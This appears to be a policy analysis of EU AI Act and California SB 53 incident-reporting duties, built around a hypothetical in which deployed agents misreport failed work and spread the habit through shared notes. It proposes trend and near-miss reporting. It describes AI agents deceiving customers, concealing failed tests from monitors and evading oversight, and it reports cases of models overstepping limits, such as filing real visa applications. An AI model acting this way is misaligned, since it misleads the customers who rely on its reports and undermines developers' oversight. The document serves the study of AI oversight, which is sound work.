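| EU incident report | No | Never, on these facts | No authority | Whether any session was a near miss, which the developer would record but not send |
| EU Model Report update | Probably | Grounds by week 12, update in about weeks 22–26 | AI Office, and perhaps the public in summary | Whether the rise materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks |
| SB 53 incident report | No | Never, on these facts | No authority | Very little, because the agents deceive customers and not the developer |
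| SB 53 internal-use summary | Only if the developer also uses the model itself | The next summary, usually within three months | OES, in confidence | Whether the habit belongs in an assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Typical developer framework | Probably | By about week 26 | Managers, then the public | Whether to measure the rate again and publish it |

The EU incident rules don't apply because misreported work is not one of the harms they list. Customers may lose a lot of money through false reports, but purely financial loss isn't on the list either. The broader reading that Bastians and Herbosch propose might cover the case, but the AI Office has not confirmed that reading.

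Some of the 31,000 affected sessions will probably be near misses. An agent might falsely report that it had installed a security update at a water company, and an engineer might notice before anyone exploited the weakness. The developer would not have to report this, but would have a specific reason to examine whether the Model Report still holds.

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires developers to widen or deepen their assessment in response to what they find through monitoring. Even the single sighting in week 6 should therefore lead the developer to investigate further, although it need not tell anyone at this point.

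By week 12, the developer would struggle to avoid updating the Model Report if the report had relied on the model's honesty. Calling the habit a reliability problem instead of misalignment wouldn't help much, because the European Commission's text of the Code lists both "lack of performance reliability" and misalignment with human intent as model propensities. The Model Report must also explain the developer's assumptions about how customers will use the model and build it into their systems. If the developer assumed that each session would start without advice from earlier agents, that assumption has failed.

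The better defence, that misreported office work poses no systemic risk, depends on what the work is. An agent that reports a failed safety test as a pass is much more dangerous than one that reports a faulty spreadsheet as correct, and the Model Report must describe any use of the model to oversee or evaluate other models.

The update would still be slow. If the new assessment and approval take two or three months, the AI Office would receive the result between weeks 22 and 26, about when the ordinary six-monthly update is due. At the same pace of growth, the habit would appear in 1 session in 100 by week 18. Its growth might well level off before then, but the Office would have no way of knowing.

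The Office could hardly have spotted the habit in the original report. Developers must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but even at the week 12 rate, five samples would have only a 0.5% chance of including a case.

The invented agents deceive thousands of people a week, but neither legal regime requires the developer to report it. Under the Code, deception includes behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", which covers lying to customers, but developers must only assess it as a source of risk, not report it as an event. California does require developers to report deception, but only when they are its target.

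SB 53's catastrophic risk category doesn't apply either. The average false report would have to cost about $32,000 for the total to reach $1 billion, and even then the damage would have to come from a single incident.

If the developer also uses the model for its own work, its next internal-use summary could mention the habit. But the summary covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, and the developer might never have assessed whether false test results pose such a risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, but here both decisions came before the habit spread.

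A framework based closely on the Code would do somewhat better. The outline in METR (2025) has headings for incident readiness, record keeping and the triggers for reassessing the framework itself, which would give an engineer somewhere to report the finding.

### If the agents deceive the developer's monitoring

If the notes also told later agents how to make a failed task look successful to the developer's monitor, this could trigger SB 53's duty to report deception. The developer would have 15 days from discovery to report it, so OES could learn of the deception roughly two months before the AI Office received an updated Model Report.

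The developer would still have to conclude that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that hiding failed software tests is far from catastrophic. But agents that can hide failed tests could also hide something worse, and this counterargument is convincing if the developer's published assessments had relied on monitoring.

The EU incident rules would still not apply, but the case for updating the Model Report would be stronger. The developer would also have grounds to reassess its framework, since the Code's examples of such grounds include safeguards that have become materially less effective.

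Concealment by the agents triggers the Californian duty but also delays it, because it makes the misalignment harder to find. If the agents hide nine cases out of ten, a review of 10,000 sessions reaches a 63% chance of finding at least one case in week 12, six weeks later than it would without concealment.

### If one session leads to a serious security breach

Suppose instead that in week 9 an agent falsely reports that it has closed a security hole in a customer's server. Intruders use the hole to steal data on a large scale. In week 14 the customer's investigators trace the breach to the false report and tell the developer.

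The EU incident duty now probably applies, and the five-day reporting period starts in week 14. The developer could dispute whether the breach was serious enough, or argue that the customer should have checked. SB 53 would still not require a report unless the breach either injured someone and fell within one of the law's categories, or caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

This one session could bring the other 31,000 to the AI Office's attention. In the root cause analysis, the developer would have to describe the notes and what it knew about their spread.

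But whether a serious breach occurs depends heavily on luck. If each of the 31,000 misreported sessions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. A developer with the same model, notes and monitoring would therefore have to file an incident report in roughly half of the possible outcomes.

### If the company only uses the model internally

If the developer never releases the model, California's internal-use summaries become the main way for an authority to learn of misalignment. A false report from the model to an employee would also deceive the developer. Such a report, for example one that hid a failed safety test, could therefore count as a critical safety incident if it met the law's other conditions.

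A company with Anthropic's policy might also owe the public an extra analysis, if it judged the increase in risk significant enough.

The EU duties are much less certain, because they depend on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market. It might count under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which says a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

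A developer whose staff in Dublin or Paris use the agents every day might therefore have to comply. This is harder to argue if all the internal use is in California.

The Commission's argument about models that escape from a test would not help here, because the invented agents never leave the company's systems.

### Why so little reaches an authority

Four features of the rules keep the spread from being reported, and removing any one of them would leave the others in place.

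The most obvious obstacle is the harm threshold in the EU incident rules and most of SB 53's categories. The hypothetical agents could misreport a hundred times as much work without crossing it.

If lawmakers dropped the harm threshold and made every deceptive session reportable, the developer would have to file 10,000 reports for week 12 alone, each about one false statement. An official who read twenty of them would learn about twenty failed tests but nothing about the growth, because reports of individual events don't include the total number of sessions.

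The Commission has faced a similar problem. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November 2026 that companies had been sending incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall view. The AI Office had therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe.

She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. This matters because the reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of a problem. Suppose two developers have the same model with the same habit, but one reviews 10,000 sessions a week and the other reviews 500. In week 12, the first is almost certain to see a case, while the second has a 39% chance. The developer that reviews fewer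 sessions can therefore go longer without having to submit a report or an update. The AI Office could object that the developer's monitoring was inadequate, but it would first have to find out how little the developer was checking.

Finally, the developer decides whether a change is material, and outsiders can dispute that judgment only if they have something to examine. In November 2026, Google DeepMind concluded in its published safety reports that its new Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, and two researchers at Redwood Research replied that the reports did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control. If the invented developer decides that its agents' new habit is immaterial, it publishes nothing for outsiders to dispute.

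California has little means of checking such decisions. The advocacy group ARI predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An employee could report the invented habit only on fairly narrow grounds, and journalists would have to notice a pattern in failures that look like successes.

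### The case for the existing duties

A defender of the current rules could say that the invented case is going roughly as it should. Nobody has been harmed, so an incident office has no emergency to handle. The developer needs to investigate the habit, remove the notes and reconsider its safety case, and the Code already requires most of that without waiting for harm. A hundredfold rise is a very clear change in propensity.

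The obligation also rests on Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's use, including the sources of those risks.

The AI Office can also request information before anyone files a report. According to Mondaq, its formal requests must warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the Office asked the hypothetical developer in week 12 for its misreporting rate, the developer would risk a fine by giving the rate measured at release.

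Commercial pressure also helps. Customers pay for an agent to do the work, and they will complain or leave if it lies about having done it. That gives the developer a stronger reason to act on this particular habit than a $1 million fine would. The developer could probably delete the notes and block new ones faster than it could write a report about them. A wider reporting duty might take up the time of the engineers who would make that fix.

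This is a good argument about mild misalignment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of it by describing the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. But CSET also says developers must do the full risk assessment at major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Nobody makes such a decision when agents copy each other's notes, so the developer has to notice the change before the assessment begins.

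The commercial argument also gets weaker as the behaviour gets more dangerous. Customers have good reason to complain about false test results, but much less reason to complain about an agent that completes their work and quietly keeps a password it shouldn't have, or one that has learned to avoid a monitor they never see. The developer's own measurements may be the only warning of such behaviour.

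In the EU, the existing duties would probably catch gradually spreading misalignment if the developer regularly measures its model's behaviour, made a specific claim about that behaviour in the Model Report, and takes a hundredfold rise seriously. They would work better if the developer finished the new assessment in weeks instead of months. In California, even that developer could record the entire spread, study it carefully and fix it without having to report it to the state.

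## What rule would make gradual change reportable?

Gradual change would become reportable if a developer had to state in advance how often it expects a misbehaviour to occur, keep measuring how often it occurs, and tell an authority when the rate rises well above the stated figure. The EU already has a rule of this kind for medical device makers.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

Device makers must report serious incidents individually, much as AI developers must. Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) adds a separate duty, called trend reporting, for incidents that are not serious and side effects that the manufacturer expected.

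One false alarm from an insulin pump is a nuisance, but if the pump sounds one every night, patients may learn to ignore it and miss a real alarm. Article 88 requires the manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of such events if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The events must also have led, or be ones that "may lead", to unacceptable risks to health or safety, so the duty can apply before anyone is hurt.

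The manufacturer compares the current figure with the frequency it documented as foreseeable. It must also specify its statistical method and observation period in its device monitoring plan, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test after seeing the data.

The European Commission's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) describes part of how this works in practice. Manufacturers set numerical thresholds in their risk analysis and count events worldwide. If a non-serious event of an unforeseen type occurs, the manufacturer analyses it, adds it to the risk file, and counts events of that type from then on. A later version, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), keeps the same trigger.

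Article 88 needs both the statistical condition and the risk condition, because large samples make tiny changes statistically significant. If a manufacturer expects 10,000 false alarms a month and gets 10,500, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but a 5% rise may not matter to anyone.

Article 88's weak point is that the manufacturer sets its own baseline, threshold and method. The article also gives no deadline in days. But authorities can assess the trend and require the manufacturer to take measures.

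It is hard to say how many problems Article 88 has caught early. When the Commission drafted its guidance, the shared EU database was not yet fully working and reports went to national systems. The evidence for counting rates in general is better. Australia's joint replacement registry, which records hip replacements and repeat operations, found in 2007 that patients with DePuy's ASR hip needed repeat operations more often than expected. Some hips of every model fail, so no single operation could have shown that the rate was too high. But DePuy did not recall the hip worldwide until August 2010, about three years after the registry found the problem.

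### Medicines and aviation

Medicine regulations also require reports on a schedule. Under the EU's Directive 2001/83/EC, the company behind a new medicine must normally submit a periodic safety update report every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. It must reassess the medicine's benefits and risks each time. It must also give sales figures and estimate how many people took the medicine, because 50 cases of liver damage among 10,000 patients are much more alarming than 50 among ten million.

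Drug regulators also look for hints of new side effects, called signals, in reports from doctors and patients. One common method doesn't require knowing how many patients took a medicine. If 2% of the reports about one medicine mention liver damage, against 0.5% for all other medicines, the ratio is 4, and someone should investigate. An AI regulator could do the same with customer complaints, for instance by checking whether complaints about one model mention invented test results unusually often.

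This method works best for unusual harms. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so extra ones caused by a medicine are easy to miss in individual reports. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a controlled trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. Mild misalignment is also easy to miss, because an agent's false report looks much like an ordinary mistake.

The rule could borrow mandatory near-miss reporting from aviation. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report events that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety, even if nothing was damaged. They normally have 72 hours to report, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The regulation also protects staff from being punished by their employers for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

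The 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 shows why such reports need to leave the company. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Soon after the crash, the United States set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA. United's near miss had produced the information TWA needed, though the case does not prove that mandatory reports prevent crashes.

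### What an AI version would have to measure

The elements below complement each other. A near-miss report can reveal a dangerous attempt the first time it happens, while a trend report is better for detecting behaviour that looks minor each time.

| Element | Borrowed from | What the developer would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated baseline for named behaviours | Devices | The rate before release, in realistic sessions that include memories other agents have filled |
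| Statistical trigger | Devices | The same behaviour, by the same method, in a random sample of real sessions each period |
| Periodic aggregate report | Medicines | Cases found, sessions checked, total sessions, and the share of cases that the checks miss |
| Mandatory near-miss reports | Aviation | Blocked attempts at serious harm, and which safeguard stopped each one |

The baseline makes a large difference in the invented case from the previous section, where agents misreport failed work increasingly often. Reviewers check 10,000 random sessions a week, or 40,000 in four weeks. If the developer stated a baseline of 1 in 100,000, it should expect 0.4 cases in that time. If the true rate still matched the baseline, reviewers would see three or more cases less than 1% of the time, so three is a reasonable trigger.

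In the second four-week period, the reviewers would find about four cases. Compared only with the one case from the first period, that is weak evidence of a rise. But if the expected number is 0.4, four or more cases would occur by chance less than once in a thousand periods. Using the expected number would give the developer about a 70% chance of reaching the trigger within eight weeks, whereas comparing successive periods would take about twelve.

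Establishing a low baseline takes many test sessions. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions without a single case. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 such sessions, but the developer should then expect four cases every four weeks. A sensible trigger would be ten cases in that period, and the behaviour would probably not spread enough to reach it until week 12.

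A developer could also state a high baseline to avoid having to report. In the EU it would have to defend that number in its Model Report, and a company that expects its agents to lie in one session out of 100 may struggle to call the risk acceptable.

The calculation treats sessions as independent, but they aren't fully independent. One bad note can affect every session that reads it, so several cases may come from a single customer's files. A real rule would have to count affected customers as well as sessions.

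Developers also cannot name every behaviour in advance. One solution, suggested by the device guidance, is for the developer to add a behaviour to its list after the first sighting. If the developer has kept old sessions, it can search them to work out how often the behaviour occurred before.

The smallest useful change to the Code would be to require an early notice. Developers must already list the conditions under which their justification for a model would fail. The AI Office could ask them to include threshold rates of misaligned behavior among those conditions, and a revised Code could require them to notify the Office within, say, five business days of a model exceeding one. The Office would then learn of the rise before the developer began a reassessment that might take months. The developer would still have to do the reassessment, and the notice would rely on the same repeated measurements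 that Redwood wants in risk reports.

California would probably need new legislation for a similar rule.

### What governments and companies have proposed

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a year after lobbying against it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring models, during training or evaluation, for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

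This would address events like the attack on Hugging Face. It would do little about gradual change after release, because it covers only monitoring for break-ins during training and evaluation. Still, any rule about rates needs a duty to monitor.

On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would expand incident reporting, cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The shorter deadline would not help with a model's habit that never becomes an incident.

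The proposal for independent testing is more promising. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a system in which the state would set baseline standards and companies would be independently tested during training, development and deployment. Licensed organisations would conduct ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. If these organisations had to repeat the same measurements on released models, they could find a rising rate of misaligned behaviour that the developer had missed or called immaterial.

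These recommendations are not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, counts triage of incident information, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. A state office could triage trend reports fairly easily, since a tenfold rise in deception is clearly more urgent than a small rise in formatting errors.

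GovAI, which wants mandatory near-miss reports, also objects that current regimes do not reliably lead to independent investigations or industry-wide lessons. The EU, for instance, does not require an outside investigation of an incident. Such investigations would matter for trends too, because a rising rate could come from shared notes, a change in customers' tasks, or a fault in the monitor.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, connects these steps with a disclosure by Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the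 copy failed to load, the model used the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The government processed none of them and each did little harm, so the repetition is the more useful warning.

Companies have also begun to disclose more by choice. OpenAI published six reports with its voluntary September policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. In one report, OpenAI said it had found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries that it used to continue its work. But the company warned that the reports should not be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Showing how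 often it occurs would require the number of sessions checked. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, so it could still add one for gradual change.

None of the proposals for trend or near-miss reporting seems to have become law by early December 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decided how, when and what to report after their models broke out, as of the end of November.

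The AI Act instructs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code as appropriate, but no formal revision of the Code's incident rules seems to be under way. The case for revising them has grown stronger since OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode does not fit cleanly into either the security breach or the serious harm category.

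### Objections to wider reporting

Requiring a report for every small deception would overwhelm the office with trivial reports, as the worked example showed. A trend rule replaces thousands of individual reports with one. A developer that tests each of 20 behaviours every four weeks makes 260 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, the office will receive about two mistaken reports a year from that developer.

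Near misses are harder to limit, because agents may often run into blocked websites and missing permissions. One solution is to require an individual report only when an agent gets past at least one safeguard in an attempt that could have caused serious harm. The developer would include the rest in the periodic totals.

Wider reporting could also discourage developers from looking for misalignment. Companies only have to report what they find, and in November California used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court. A rule about rates would therefore have to require a minimum amount of monitoring and make developers tell the regulator how many sessions they checked.

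A further step, modeled on aviation's protections, would be to bar regulators from fining a developer merely for reporting a rise promptly. The protection should not cover a company that reported the rise and then ignored it. Independent auditors can also help, but they have their own incentives. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the labs, according to CalMatters. The recommendations therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies.

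Developers also replace or update their models every few weeks, so a baseline may be out of date before anyone has collected enough data. Device makers have the same problem, though their products change more slowly. Article 88 lets them compare a device with its "category or group", and the Commission's draft recommends including events from older devices of similar design. AI developers could likewise track a family of models and carry the baseline over to each new release unless they can justify a change, so that they can't reset the count with every update.

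The measuring tools change too. If a new monitor catches 80% of misreported work and the old one caught 40%, the recorded rate doubles even though the agents behave as before. The developer can run both monitors for one period, or apply the new one to stored sessions, and adjust the baseline. This adjustment won't help if customers start giving agents harder tasks. The rate may then rise because of the tasks, and the developer would have to report figures for each type of task separately. The overall rise could still be worth reporting, since customers would be receiving more false reports.

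Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to reporting than to the monitoring behind it. A trend report can consist of counts and a description of the behaviour, without any customer's documents. The public can't request incident reports filed under SB 53, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. A developer that doesn't want competitors to know how many sessions its model handles could give that number only to the regulator.

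But a person or a program has to examine customers' work to find the cases. Some customers will refuse, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive uses. Developers could ask them to run the monitor on their own systems and send back only totals. Developers would probably still have less complete data than device makers do, and they should state in the report how much of the model's use it covers.

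The last objection is cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, warned that OpenAI's proposal could become a "moat" around established developers. Smaller companies would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology, policies and review committees. When OpenAI opposed stricter state rules in 2025, it also wrote that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. Kimura accepted that the safeguards may still be necessary.

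Lawmakers could keep SB 53's revenue threshold for the trend rule, or base the required sample size on how much customers use a model. Checking 1,000 sessions a week instead of 10,000 would take about six people instead of more than 60, but the developer in the invented case would have only about an even chance of reaching a trigger by week 12. Software could do most of the checking at lower cost, with people reviewing a sample of the sessions it flags and the sessions it passes.

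Exempting small developers has a drawback, because their models can be dangerous too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover open models and agents too. A trend rule would be hard to apply to open models, since the developer of a model that anyone can download usually can't see how people use it. Public complaint channels and the ratio method from medicine would suit those models better, and whoever runs the reporting system would then bear most of the cost.
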